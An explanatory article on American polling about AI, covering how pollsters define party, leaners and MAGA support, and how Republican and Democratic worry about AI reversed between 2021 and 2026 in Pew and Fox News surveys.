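# Party, MAGA support and worry about AI in American polls

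## How polls measure party, MAGA support and worry about AI

Since 2021, the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling institute, has asked Americans whether the growing use of artificial intelligence in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. Media organisations and universities now also ask about AI. Until 2024, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to tell Pew that AI worried them. By 2026, Democrats were more worried than Republicans, and people who named neither party were often as negative as Democrats. Republicans were divided, partly between those who support "Make America Great Again" (MAGA), the movement around President Donald Trump, and those who do not.

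Poll results on party, MAGA support and worry about AI depend on how pollsters group people and what they ask them. Two competent firms can place the same voter in different groups, and "worry about AI" can mean fear for one's job or for the human species.

### Party and the people in between

Party identification is the party a respondent names when asked. It differs from party registration, which some states do not have, and from past vote. AP-NORC (2026), the polling centre of the Associated Press and the research institute NORC at the University of Chicago, asked 2,596 adults in April 2026 whether they considered themselves "a Democrat, a Republican, an Independent or none of these". About 26% chose Democrat and 28% Republican, so nearly half chose neither party. AP-NORC then asked the rest which party they leaned towards, and 11% of all adults leaned Democratic and 10% Republican. Including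 these people, whom pollsters call leaners, 37% of adults were Democrats and 38% Republicans. The other 25% were "pure" independents.

Polling firms then classify leaners differently. Pew usually groups them with the party they lean toward and reports two groups, Republicans and Democrats. Fox News (2026) also assigns leaners to the parties but shows the rest as a third group, which made up 19% of registered voters in its early March 2026 poll. The polling firm Echelon Insights (2026) had only 8% in that group that month. YouGov, an online survey firm, keeps leaners among the independents in *Who are the non-MAGA Republicans*, an article on the polls it runs with *The Economist*. It weights its sample so that 31% are Democrats and 33% are Republicans, based on their most recent answer around the 2024 election, which leaves more than a third of the public outside both parties.

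An "independent" in one poll may be a Republican in another, depending on how the poll classifies people who lean toward a party. This choice also affects how closely independents, as a group, appear to follow politics. Marquette Law School (2026) tabulated its April national poll of 982 adults both ways. Counting leaners as independents gave 344 independents, 37% of whom followed politics most of the time. Counting leaners with their preferred party left 149 independents, 17% of whom did.

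Counting leaners as party members can also change a party's figure. Suppose 40% of people who call themselves Republicans worry about something, and 60% of Republican leaners do. With AP-NORC's shares, a pollster who counts leaners separately reports 40% for Republicans, and one who includes them reports 45% from the same answers. This is a composition effect, a gap or change that comes from who belongs to a group. If Republican leaners resemble other independents in their view of AI, including them will tend to make Republicans look more worried and shrink the party gap (the percentage of Democrats giving an answer minus the percentage of Republicans giving it). A ten-point gap in a Pew poll is therefore not quite comparable to a ten-point gap in a YouGov poll.

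### Finding the MAGA supporters

Voter files don't record MAGA support, so pollsters have to ask about it, and their questions differ. Many ask Republicans a yes-or-no question. In the Reagan Institute's *U.S. National Survey of Foreign Policy Attitudes* (2026), pollsters asked Republicans and Republican leaners whether they considered themselves supporters of the movement. Eleven per cent of those who said yes had first called themselves independent, and YouGov would have left them out of its MAGA Republican group. Until October 2025, YouGov asked Republicans whether they identified as MAGA Republicans. Since then it has asked everyone whether they are MAGA supporters, and it reports results for the Republicans who say yes.

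AP-NORC also asks all adults the MAGA question, and 23% said yes in April 2026. YouGov finds that MAGA identity is very rare outside Republicans and Republican leaners, so nearly all of that 23% should be among the 38% of adults in those two groups. That makes about 60% of Republicans and leaners MAGA, close to YouGov's figure of 62%.

Fewer Republicans identify with MAGA when the question is stricter. According to *The MAGA Party* (2025), an article on the website of the Republican strategist Karl Rove, 71% of Republicans told NBC News in spring 2025 that they were part of the movement, up from 55% the previous November. Newsweek's *Three Polls That Show Donald Trump is Losing His Base* (2025) reports that in another NBC survey, in April 2025, 57% of Republicans aligned *primarily* with MAGA, and that this share fell to 50% by early December. The samples differ too, but the wording probably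 explains much of the gap between 71% and 57%. Some firms ask about Trump instead of MAGA. In March 2026, Echelon Insights asked Republicans and leaners whether they were primarily supporters of Trump or of the party; 42% chose Trump and 50% chose the party.

POLITICO's pollster, Public First, asks people who voted for Trump in 2024 whether they are MAGA. In a November 2025 online poll of 2,098 adults, 55% of Trump voters said they were and about 38% said they were not, according to Particle.news' *Poll Finds MAGA-Non-MAGA Split in Trump’s 2024 Coalition as Approval Slips*. These "non-MAGA Trump voters" only partly overlap with YouGov's "non-MAGA Republicans". POLITICO's group leaves out the 26% of non-MAGA Republicans who, by YouGov's count, did not vote for Trump in 2024. It also includes non-MAGA Trump voters who now call themselves independents, whom YouGov's group leaves out.

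A third method is to ask whether people view MAGA favourably. Marquette Law School (2026) asks all respondents this and counts the Republicans who say yes as MAGA Republicans. This method counts more people, because people can like a movement without joining it. In a July 2026 poll for the news site Puck (2026), 32% of voters viewed MAGA favourably, compared with the 23% of adults who had called themselves supporters in April, though voters and adults are different populations.

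| Poll | Who answered | Test for MAGA | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBC News, spring 2025, in *The MAGA Party* | Republicans | Part of the movement | 71% | not given |
| POLITICO, November 2025, in Particle.news | 2024 Trump voters | Identifies as MAGA | 55% | about 38% |
| NBC News, November–December 2025, in Newsweek | Republicans | Aligns primarily with MAGA | 50% | not given |
| Marquette Law School, April 2026 | Republicans | Favourable opinion | 68% | 30% |
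| AP-NORC, April 2026 | All adults | Supporter | 23% | 75% |
| YouGov, May 2026 | Republicans | Supporter | 62% | not given |
| Puck, July 2026 | All voters | Favourable opinion | 32% | 57% |

A smaller difficulty is that polls classify undecided Republicans differently. YouGov leaves out those who are not sure whether they support MAGA. Navigator Research's *Navigator Update 12.18.2025* (2025) counts them as non-MAGA, and Marquette groups the 3% of Republicans who have not heard enough about the movement with those who dislike it.

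The size of the MAGA group also changes. YouGov's share of MAGA Republicans rose from 38% in September 2022 to 62% in May 2026. Marquette's peaked at 80% in May 2025 and had fallen to 68% by April 2026. In October 2026, according to UA.News' *MAGA rating among US independent voters reaches minus 61 points*, the CNN analyst Harry Enten put the movement's net rating (favourable minus unfavourable) at minus 41 among all Americans. Puck's July figures, which come from a different source, give minus 25. When lukewarm supporters stop using the label, the remaining MAGA group is more committed on average, and the non-MAGA group gains people who recently identified as MAGA. Average views of AI in both groups can therefore shift even if no one changes their mind about AI.

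### Who MAGA Republicans are

MAGA Republicans are more conservative than other Republicans. In Marquette's April poll, 83% of MAGA Republicans called themselves very or somewhat conservative, compared with 47% of non-MAGA Republicans. A slim majority of the non-MAGA group chose "moderate". YouGov, using its own definition of MAGA Republicans, found that 41% of them were very conservative, compared with 16% of other Republicans.

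YouGov also found that 29% of MAGA Republicans were 65 or older, compared with 18% of non-MAGA Republicans, and that 30% had a college degree, compared with 48%. The Reagan Institute interviewed 373 MAGA Republicans in May and June 2026 and found that 19% were 65 or older, 37% had a four-year degree or more, and only 67% called themselves conservative. Its group includes leaners and YouGov's does not, which may explain part of the difference between the two surveys. In both, most MAGA Republicans had no college degree.

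Age and schooling may affect how much someone uses AI and what they fear from it. A gap between MAGA and other Republicans on an AI question might therefore reflect loyalty to Trump, or it might arise because MAGA Republicans are older and less schooled. Attention to politics might also explain it, since 58% of MAGA Republicans told YouGov that they follow public affairs most of the time, compared with 43% of other Republicans.

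On many political questions, non-MAGA Republicans are closer to independents than to MAGA Republicans. In YouGov's May 2026 poll, 65% of non-MAGA Republicans and 67% of independents said the economy was getting worse. The figure for MAGA Republicans was very likely 18%, as reported in Brookings' *MAGA Republicans won the party but may lose the future* (2026), which cites the same poll. YouGov's article gives 34% for both MAGA Republicans and all Republicans, but those figures can't both be right if 65% of non-MAGA Republicans agreed. The 18% figure is consistent with 34% for all Republicans.

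### What pollsters ask about AI

Perceived AI risk, i.e. how dangerous a respondent says AI is, covers several separate worries, and pollsters reach them with different questions.

Some poll questions measure people's general feeling about AI. Pew asks about concern and excitement, and Marquette asks whether the development of AI is a good or a bad thing for society. In April 2026, 70% of adults told Marquette it was bad. Such questions are easy to repeat from year to year, but they combine everything a person associates with AI, from unwanted chatbots to mass unemployment. Pollsters also ask whether AI development is moving too fast. A person can think it is and still expect AI to do more good than harm.

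Some questions are about specific harms, such as lost jobs, invasion of privacy, faked videos or humans losing control of AI systems. Extinction is the most extreme harm covered, and the wording of the question matters, because someone may agree that AI *could* wipe out humanity but think it very unlikely that it *will*. Policy questions cover remedies, such as safety tests before release, a pause or a ban. The answers also reflect what respondents think of government, so a Republican who fears AI but distrusts federal regulators may oppose a rule that a less fearful Democrat supports.

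Even the word "concerned" can mislead. When the Reagan Institute asked about China developing more advanced AI than the United States, 82% of MAGA Republicans said they were concerned, but many of them may want American AI to move faster.

Grouping answers differently can also change which party appears more worried. Suppose 35 of every 100 Democrats call AI a "very serious" risk, 30 "somewhat serious" and 35 "not serious", while the figures for Republicans are 25, 50 and 25. A journalist who combines the first two answers would report that Republicans worry more, by 75 to 65. Another who counts only "very serious" would report that Democrats worry more, by 35 to 25. This reversal can occur whenever one party's answers spread towards the ends of the scale while the other's gather in the middle. The combined figure measures how widespread worry is, and the "very serious" figure measures how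 many people worry strongly, so one can't be used to check the other.

### Who answers

AP-NORC draws its respondents from a probability panel, a standing group that researchers recruit at random from a list of the population. NORC's list covers about 97% of American households, and its staff contact the selected households by post, email, telephone and in person. After refusals at each stage, the cumulative response rate for the April 2026 poll was 7.1%. Marquette also uses a probability panel. Fox News (2026) instead samples at random from a national list of registered voters and reaches them by telephone or text message, so its results leave out unregistered adults, whom AP-NORC and Marquette include.

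YouGov selects respondents from a panel of volunteers so that together they resemble the country. All these organisations then weight their results, counting some respondents as more than one person and others as less, until the sample matches known totals. YouGov weights by party identification and past vote, AP-NORC by past vote, and Fox by neither. Nobody can weight by MAGA support, because there is no official count of MAGA supporters. MAGA Republicans may plausibly be more willing than others to answer a given survey, since they are more interested in politics, and the pollster has no direct way to correct for this.

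### The margin of error on a gap

Even a perfectly drawn sample differs from the population by chance. The margin of error is the most that pollsters expect chance to move a figure in 95% of samples. For a simple random sample of *n* people, and an answer that half of them give, it is 98 percentage points divided by the square root of *n*. That formula gives ±3.3 points for the 882 Republicans and leaners in AP-NORC's April poll. AP-NORC reports ±4.3 for them, because weighting makes a sample less informative than its size suggests, and ±3.8 for the 1,198 Democrats and leaners.

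The gap between the parties carries the error of both. The two errors are independent and sometimes partly cancel, so one adds their squares and takes the root:

√(4.3² + 3.8²) = √32.9 ≈ 5.7

A 10-point party gap in that poll could therefore reflect a true gap of about 4 to 16 points, and a 5-point gap could reflect no true difference between the parties.

That poll was unusually large. In December 2025 AP-NORC (2025) interviewed 1,146 adults, a more typical number, including 415 Republicans (±6.2) and 507 Democrats (±6.0). The margin on the party gap rises to ±8.6. If the Republicans split roughly 60 to 40 into MAGA and non-MAGA, the groups have 249 and 166 people, with margins of about ±8.0 and ±9.8 if weighting reduces precision as much as before. The gap between them then has a margin of nearly ±13, or more than ±13 in a poll of exactly 1,000 adults. Testing whether the MAGA gap widened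 between two such polls means subtracting one uncertain gap from another, which raises the margin to about ±18.

Pollsters have partial remedies for small subgroup samples. YouGov averages several consecutive polls when it describes non-MAGA Republicans. The Reagan Institute interviewed 338 extra MAGA Republicans under 30 so that it could report on young supporters. Fox publishes results only for subgroups of at least 100 people, though with 100 people the margin of error is still about ±10 points before accounting for weighting.

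In early September 2025, the research firm Global Strategy Group asked 1,000 registered voters for their party and then whether they supported the MAGA movement. It found a 66-point gap between MAGA Republicans and other Republicans on the state of the economy, according to Axios' *The growing chasm between MAGA and non-MAGA Republicans on Trump's economy*. Axios doesn't give the two percentages behind the gap, so it may be a difference between net scores ("better" minus "worse"), which can be as large as 200 points and has about twice the margin of error of a difference between two percentages. Either way, a 66-point gap would be far outside what chance could explain, while a 10-point MAGA gap on an AI question in a single poll of that size would not be.

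## Pew's yearly question since 2021: the party gap closes, then reverses

Pew has asked Americans the same basic question about AI once a year from 2021 to 2026. In the latest wording (Pew Research Center, 2026), respondents say whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited. Pew randomises the order of the first two answers. The 2021 question instead referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs" and first explained that these learn tasks humans typically do, such as recognising speech. In each party, the share who were more concerned than excited was the same in 2021 and 2022, and the other answers moved by no more than 2 points, so the new wording probably made little difference.

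The question compares two feelings but doesn't measure how strong either is. A terrified person and a mildly uneasy one both count as "more concerned" if neither is excited. A respondent can also leave that category by becoming excited about AI while worrying as much as before.

Pew draws its respondents from its American Trends Panel, a probability panel it recruits by post from random addresses. In June 2026, 3,488 members took part. According to Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026), they included 1,513 Republicans (±2.8 points) and 1,826 Democrats (±2.6), counting leaners with their party. Of the members Pew invited, 86% responded, but the cumulative response rate was 3%. Pew weights the sample by party, 2024 vote and other factors.

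| Survey | All adults | Republicans | Democrats | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 31% | −14 |
| December 2022 | 38% | 45% | 31% | −14 |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 59% | 46% | −13 |
| August 2024 | 51% | 55% | 46% | −9 |
| June 2025 | 50% | 50% | 51% | +1 |
| June 2026 | 52% | 49% | 56% | +7 |

The table uses the party breakdown by Pew Research Center (2026) to show the share of each group who were more concerned than excited. A minus sign in the last column means Republicans were the more concerned party.

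Concern rose sharply between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, by 14 points among Republicans and 15 among Democrats, so the gap between them barely changed. OpenAI had released its chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, and AI was suddenly all over the news. Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* (2023), based on a survey of 11,201 adults, shows that more people had heard a lot about AI. But concern had risen by 16 points among those people and by 19 among those who had heard a little, so greater awareness alone can't account for the increase. One analyst told TechNewsWorld that when Pew asked about AI in 2021, people "were thinking about very different technologies". If so, Republicans and Democrats were both forming views of a new kind of technology in 2023.

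Since then the national figure has hardly moved, but Republican concern fell 10 points from 2023 to 2026 while Democratic concern rose 10. In June 2025 the parties were about equally concerned. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) called this a notable shift, but noted that the parties still disagreed about who could regulate AI. Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* treated it as a rare consensus. A year later concern was 7 points higher among Democrats, with a margin of error of about ±3.8 on that gap. The 6-point change in the gap since 2025 is less certain, with a margin of about ±5 when the 2026 margins are scaled to the 2025 sample of 5,023 adults.

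Few of the Republicans who left the "more concerned" category became enthusiasts. The share who were equally concerned and excited rose from 31% in 2023 to 40% in 2026, while the share who were more excited than concerned rose only from 9% to 10%. Among Democrats, the share who were more excited fell from 21% in 2021 to 9% in 2026. About one in ten people in each party was an enthusiast in 2026, but Democrats were more often worried and Republicans more often ambivalent.

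### Liberals and conservatives moved, and moderates hardly did

Pew Research Center found that concern among liberal Democrats rose from 45% in 2023 to 63% in 2026, while concern among conservative Republicans fell by 14 points. Concern did not change significantly among moderate and conservative Democrats or among moderate and liberal Republicans.

These shifts are about the right size to explain the whole change in each party. If moderate and liberal Republicans had not moved, conservatives would need to be about 71% of the party for their 14-point fall to produce a 10-point fall overall. Marquette's April 2026 figures for MAGA and other Republicans imply about that share. For Democrats, the same calculation requires liberals to be 56% of the party.

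In 2023 liberal Democrats were about as concerned as the average Democrat (45% against 46%), but by 2026 they were 7 points more concerned. Ideology thus began to divide Democrats on AI only after the chatbot boom, so liberals probably do not have a long-standing objection to the technology.

Pew breaks Republicans down here by ideology, not by MAGA support. Most MAGA Republicans are conservative, so the fall in concern probably took place largely among them. But many non-MAGA Republicans are conservative too, and the Pew series can't show whether their concern also fell.

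### Jobs: only Democrats changed their answer

In August 2024 and June 2026, Pew also asked whether AI would lead to more jobs, fewer jobs or not much difference in the United States over the next 20 years. Respondents could also say they were not sure.

| Expect fewer jobs | August 2024 | June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 64% | 71% | +7 |
| Republicans | 70% | 68% | −2 |
| Democrats | 58% | 75% | +17 |
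| Party gap | −12 | +7 | +19 |

The party gap on job losses swung by 19 points in under two years, more than on the general question, and almost all of the swing came from Democrats. Republicans were about as likely in 2026 as in 2024 to expect AI to reduce jobs, even though fewer of them were more concerned than excited about AI. Only 7% of Republicans expected AI to create more jobs, up from 4%. Either they gave job losses less weight, or something else about AI began to appeal to them.

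Expecting fewer jobs isn't quite the same as worrying, because someone near retirement may expect large losses and feel unaffected by them. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) shows that the share expecting fewer jobs rose most among adults under 30, who have most of their careers ahead of them. It went from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026, compared with a rise from 58% to 63% among people aged 65 and over.

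### Why Republicans had been the more worried party

One possible reason is that Republicans were older and less schooled, and that older and less schooled people worried more about AI. Both halves are true, but the effect is small. In 2023, 61% of people aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited, against 42% of those under 30. If every Republican and Democrat had held the average view of their age group, about 53% of Republicans and 52% of Democrats would have been concerned, a gap of 1 point where Pew measured 13. (The sum uses Pew's party shares for each age group and takes under-30s as a fifth of adults.)

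Education also explains little of the party gap. Pew Research Center's *How Americans think about artificial intelligence* (2022) puts concern in the 2021 survey at 40% among people without a bachelor's degree and 32% among graduates. The share of graduates was then roughly 9 points higher among Democrats than among Republicans, so education would account for less than 1 point of the party gap (9% of the 8-point difference in concern).

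Researchers at the time looked to conservatism itself for an explanation. Castelo and Ward (2021), in *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, found in five survey experiments that political conservatives were less comfortable with AI and trusted it less. In University College Dublin's *Conservatives less accepting of new technology due to traditional morals* (2024), Marius Claudy argued that conservatives resist innovations that seem impure or that threaten social order and tradition, such as AI, mRNA vaccines and lab-grown meat. NatCen, a British social research institute, summed up the American studies similarly and added that conservatives who saw AI as risky still tended to oppose regulating it.

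These accounts fit the years up to 2024 well but the later ones badly, because moral outlooks change slowly and, among Republicans, concern fell most in the conservative group the theory describes. Conservatism may still make people more cautious about new technology, but by 2026 a stronger influence was reducing conservative Republicans' concern.

A more political explanation is that people in 2021 associated AI with social media companies and censorship. Pew's survey that year asked at length about the programs these companies use to find false information. Most of the public thought the programs were probably or definitely causing political censorship, and Republicans were substantially more negative about them than Democrats. Republicans also worried more about intrusive uses of AI. AllSides' *Here's Where Republicans and Democrats Agree on Artificial Intelligence* reports Pew figures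 in which 80% of Republicans and 69% of Democrats were concerned about AI making important decisions in people's lives, while 79% of Republicans and 71% of Democrats were concerned about AI knowing people's thoughts. Many Republicans saw the companies behind AI as being on the other side politically. John Gerzema, chief executive of the polling firm Harris, told Axios (2026) that the public had placed Big Tech on the left in his firm's surveys for a decade.

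This explanation allows for a quick reversal. If Republicans distrusted AI because they distrusted its makers, they could warm to it once the makers seemed friendlier to them. But the explanation rests on the two attitudes appearing together, since Pew did not ask people whether their view of social media companies shaped their view of AI.

In July 2023, most Republicans and Democrats agreed, at least in the abstract, that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. YouGov asked 1,001 voters about this online from 18 to 21 July, and the AI Policy Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches* reports that 76% of all voters, 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans thought it could. The 3-point gap between the parties is well within chance for a poll of that size. But when Pew began interviewing ten days later, it found Republicans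 13 points more concerned than Democrats about AI in daily life.

The institute, which commissioned the poll, is a think tank that advocates policies to limit extreme risks from AI. Its question was easy to agree with because it asked only what AI "could eventually" do. In April 2023 YouGov had asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI would cause the end of the human race, and only 46% said they were very or somewhat concerned. Polling voters rather than all adults can't explain much of that 30-point gap.

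The institute's director, Daniel Colson, spoke of "a broad consensus" at a time when nearly every issue was polarised. That was a fair description of views on the extinction question and on slowing AI down, which 72% of voters favoured, but it fitted general feeling about AI less well. AI Impacts, a research group, reviewed the polls of 2023 and concluded that young people, men, college-educated people and Democrats were more optimistic about AI, while support for regulation was similar in both parties.

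### Changed minds or changed parties

Republican concern may have fallen because Republicans changed their minds, or because worried people left the party and unworried people joined it (a composition effect). The change among Democrats could also have either cause. Pew's figures are repeated cross-sections, meaning that each survey measures the groups as they stood that month, so they show how far a group's average moved but not whether the same people changed their views.

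The national figures make the second reading a serious possibility. In both 2023 and 2026, 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI, which is what Pew would have found if nobody had changed their mind about AI and people had only moved to the party that matched their view.

Party sizes allow a rough test of whether party switching alone could explain the drop. Pew Research Center's *Party Affiliation Fact Sheet (NPORS)* (2026), which reports a separate yearly survey, puts Republicans and leaners at 45% of adults in 2023 and 43% in 2026, and Democrats and leaners at 47% in both years. Concerned Republicans were therefore about 26.6% of all adults in 2023 (59% of 45%) and 21.1% in 2026 (49% of 43%). For switching alone to explain this, 5.5% of all adults, or about one Republican in eight, would have had to leave the party, all of them concerned about AI, and another 3.5% of adults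 would have had to join, none of them concerned.

Suppose, more realistically, that 70% of those who left the party were concerned, as were 40% of those who joined. Then about a third of the Republicans of 2023 would have had to leave within three years, and nearly as many people would have had to join.

The timing doesn't fit either, because Republican concern fell by 9 points between 2023 and 2025, when the party's share of adults was steady or slightly up. It fell by only 1 point between 2025 and 2026, when the party shrank from 46% to 43%. Other pollsters also found that Republicans lost ground in that last year. ABC News (2026) reports that Gallup's quarterly averages had the parties level in early 2025 and Republicans behind by 39% to 49% in early 2026.

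One group did move as the composition explanation requires. Adults under 30, then the least concerned age group, shifted towards the Republicans, from 38% in 2023 to 47% in 2024. This shift would have lowered Republican concern by a little under 1 point. By 2026 they were back at 38%, but Republican concern had not gone back up.

The changes by age are hard to explain unless many people changed their minds. Concern among under-30s rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026, while concern among people aged 50 to 64 fell from 59% to 47%. The two shifts largely cancel out in the national figure. Neither group's party make-up changed much. About a quarter of the under-30s turned 30 over those three years, and younger adults took their place. For that turnover alone to produce a 13-point rise, the newcomers would have had to be about 52 points more concerned than the people they replaced.

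The jobs question supports the same conclusion more directly. The share of all adults who expect fewer jobs rose by 7 points, and people moving between parties can't change a national total.

In a variant of the composition argument, Axios suggested that the shift between the parties partly reflects the anxieties of younger people, who lean left. Younger adults did become more worried, but this explains little of the party gap. If Republicans and Democrats had each held the average view of their age group in 2026, the gap would have been about a third of a point, but Pew measured 7 points. Young Democrats may well have moved more than young Republicans, in which case party mattered within the age group.

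Pew surveys a panel, which follows the same people over time, and many of its members have probably answered the AI question more than once. Pew could therefore separate changes in opinion from changes in who identifies with each party by comparing the 2023 and 2026 answers of people who kept the same party. Its articles on the question compare group percentages instead. Until someone publishes the individual changes, the best estimate is that changes in party makeup explain a point or two of the shift in each party and that changed opinions explain the rest.

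### When the parties crossed

In Pew's surveys, Republicans were 9 points more concerned about AI than Democrats in August 2024, but the parties were level in June 2025. Between those surveys, Trump won the November 2024 election and returned to office in January 2025. Republican concern had already fallen from 59% to 55% by August 2024, so part of the decline came before either event.

A daily survey narrows down when the reversal happened. *Support for AI Development* (Jones 2024, updated June 2026) describes an automated system that asks 11 new people a day how far they agree with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence". Jones, a sociologist at Stony Brook University, recruits them from Prolific, a website where people answer surveys for pay. By the end of May 2026 the system had collected 8,551 answers, scored from −3 to +3. Monthly average support among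 Republicans overtook support among Democrats in December 2024 and stayed higher.

That is after the election but before Trump took office, so his actions as president can't have caused the crossing. The date is approximate because the sample was 11 people a day, or about 335 a month, split among Democrats, Republicans and the rest. People who take online surveys for money may also like AI more than most. Support for development also measures something different from concern. Average support was still positive in May 2026, at 0.46, when about half of Pew's respondents were more concerned than excited. But the party change goes in the same direction in both sources, and Jones found that the difference in trend between the parties was far larger than chance would produce.

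Jones guesses that Republicans may have liked the growing commercial use of AI, that Democrats may have disliked its association with Elon Musk, or that people may see more to gain from a powerful technology when their own party is about to hold power. The reputation of AI companies shifted in the same direction. In the Harris survey that Axios reported, OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026.

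Pew's series alone can't show whether people worry more about AI when their party is out of power. All four surveys in which Republicans were the more worried party took place under Joe Biden, a Democrat, and the two since then took place under Trump. Pew did not ask the question during Trump's first term. The figures up to 2024 could therefore reflect either Republican distrust of AI or an opposition party's distrust of whatever is happening in the country. However, Democrats' concern rose by 15 points between 2022 and 2023, while their party held the presidency.

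The reversal was complete by 28 June 2026, when Pew finished its latest interviews. Trump's posts calling the danger of AI a hoax came more than two months later, in September, so they can't have caused it.

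## The Fox News polls: MAGA supporters who like AI and fear losing control to it

Pew's yearly question can't show how MAGA supporters differ from other Republicans on AI. Fox News publishes some AI results for MAGA supporters separately, and in early 2026 those results looked contradictory. MAGA supporters were among the voters most likely to fear that AI will take control of humans, and in a poll a few weeks later they were among the most likely to view it favourably.

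The Democratic firm Beacon Research and the Republican firm Shaw & Company Research run the Fox polls together. For each poll they interview about 1,000 registered voters from a national voter file, most of them by phone. In the poll that asked about losing control, 746 people spoke to live interviewers and 258 answered online through a link sent by text message. Interviewers try an unanswered number about six times, according to Fox News, and quotas keep the sample at 53% women. The published margin of ±3 points comes from the formula for a simple random sample of 1,000 people, which doesn't account for weighting, so the real margins are somewhat wider.

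| Question | Poll | All | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | MAGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is bad for society | June 2025 | 47% | 46% | 58% | 42% | not given |
| Confident that government can regulate AI | June 2025 | 38% | 30% | 25% | 52% | not given |
| Same question | January 2026 | 36% | not given | not given | not given | 57% |
| Concerned that AI will take control of humans | 28 February–2 March 2026 | 52% | not given | not given | 58% | 61% |
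| Comfortable with autonomous weapons | 20–23 March 2026 | 37% | 27% | not given | 52% | 58% |
| Favourable opinion of AI | April 2026 | 43% | not given | not given | 53% | 57% |
| Unfavourable opinion of AI | April 2026 | 54% | 61% | 64% | not given | not given |

### The fear and the liking

In the poll of 28 February to 2 March 2026, 52% of voters were extremely or very concerned that AI will eventually take control of humans, and 47% were not very or not at all concerned. The most worried groups that Fox News listed were very conservative voters (63%), MAGA supporters (61%), voters with household incomes under $50,000 (59%), Hispanic voters (58%) and Republicans (58%).

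The article gives no figure for Democrats or independents, but the published figures imply an average for the two groups combined. Republicans made up 41% of the sample, according to the party shares that Fox News (2026) lists for its recent polls. Since 58% of Republicans and 52% of all voters were concerned, about 48% of everyone else must have been. This 10-point gap has a margin of error of about ±6 points, so Republicans very probably worried more than other voters about this outcome. On Pew's general question that June, Democrats were more concerned than Republicans by 7 points.

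In its poll of 17 to 20 April, Fox asked respondents whether they had a favourable or unfavourable opinion of several people and institutions, and of "artificial intelligence technology". Overall, 43% viewed the technology favourably and 54% unfavourably. Fox News reports that 53% of Republicans viewed it favourably, as did 57% of Republicans who identify as MAGA. Among other voters, 61% of Democrats and 64% of independents viewed it unfavourably.

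### Estimating the non-MAGA Republicans

The April article doesn't say how many non-MAGA Republicans liked AI. If MAGA supporters are two thirds of Republicans, the figure follows from the other two, because the Republican average is a weighted mean of both groups:

53 = ⅔ × 57 + ⅓ × *x*, so *x* = 45

The assumption that two thirds of Republicans are MAGA supporters fits the 62% that YouGov and the 68% that Marquette University found in spring 2026. It also fits Fox's poll of 20 to 23 March, in which 58% of MAGA Republicans, 40% of non-MAGA Republicans and 52% of all Republicans were comfortable with the US military using autonomous weapons. Those percentages are compatible only if MAGA supporters were about two thirds of Republicans, or between 61% and 72% allowing for rounding.

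Allowing for that range of shares and for rounding in the April percentages, between 40% and 49% of non-MAGA Republicans viewed AI favourably. Sampling error adds more uncertainty. The poll had about 430 Republicans, which implies about 290 MAGA supporters and 140 others, so the 12-point gap between them (57% against 45%) has a margin of error of about ±10 points. MAGA Republicans probably did like AI more than other Republicans, but the true difference could be as small as 2 points.

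The same calculation for the control question puts non-MAGA Republicans at about 52%, the same as voters in general and 9 points below MAGA supporters. The margin of error is again about ±10 points, so the poll can't establish that MAGA supporters fear losing control more than other Republicans do. It is safer to conclude that they fear it no less, which is still odd given that they like AI.

### Whether the same people hold both views

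Fox asked about control and about general opinion of AI in different polls, seven weeks apart, so the MAGA supporters who like AI might not be the same people who fear losing control to it.

Some MAGA supporters must both like AI and fear that it will take control. If 57% like AI and 61% have this fear, at least 18% must do both, because the two figures add up to 118%. Allowing for sampling error in both polls, the minimum is still about 10%. If the two views were unrelated, about 35% of MAGA supporters would hold both. Among all voters, the figures are 43% and 52%, which add up to less than 100%, so it is possible that no one holds both views.

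In March, Fox asked about autonomous weapons, which it described as choosing and attacking targets "with limited or no direct human control". A majority of Republicans were comfortable with them. But when Fox next asked the same people who should make the final decision on a strike that could kill people, at least 90% of Republicans said a human should have to make it. So at least 42% of Republicans were comfortable with the weapons and also insisted on a human decision. Among MAGA Republicans, the share would be at least 43% even if every Republican who would leave that decision to AI were a MAGA supporter.

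Those answers don't strictly contradict each other, since "limited" control can include a final human decision. But they suggest that many Republicans approve of powerful AI on the assumption that people will stay in charge of it. Someone who thinks this way could well like AI and still be very concerned about people losing control of it.

### Why both answers can be sincere

Favourable opinions of AI are often mild. Only 11% of all voters had a strongly favourable opinion of AI in April, while 32% had a somewhat favourable one, according to Fox News (2026). Fox's format also leaves few people in the middle, as only 2% gave no opinion. In an NBC News survey of 1,000 registered voters, taken from 27 February to 3 March, 33% of Republicans viewed AI positively and 33% negatively, so a third took neither side, according to Newsmax's *Poll* (2026). Some of the 53% of Republicans whom Fox counted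 as favourable would probably have been neutral in NBC's poll.

People also judge AI differently in different parts of life. In November 2025, half of voters told Fox News that AI was a good thing in their day-to-day life, but only 37% said it was good for society. In April 2026, only 13% thought AI mostly helps people's privacy. At least 30% of voters therefore had a favourable opinion of AI without believing that it mostly helps privacy.

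For Republicans, competition with other countries may be a large part of AI's appeal. It was the only one of the six areas in the April poll where more voters said AI helps (38%) than hurts (32%). Democrats and independents leaned towards "hurts" by at least 10 points in every area, so for voters overall to lean towards "helps" by 6 points, Republicans must have leaned that way by about 25 points or more. A voter can want the United States to lead in AI while fearing what AI may eventually do, and may even want the lead because of that fear.

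The control question also asks about humanity, at an unspecified date. In June 2026 Fox again asked people whether they feel they control technology or it controls them. In Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*, 79% said they were in control, with Republicans slightly more likely than Democrats to say so. Republicans were more worried than Democrats about AI controlling humans but, if anything, more confident in their own control of technology.

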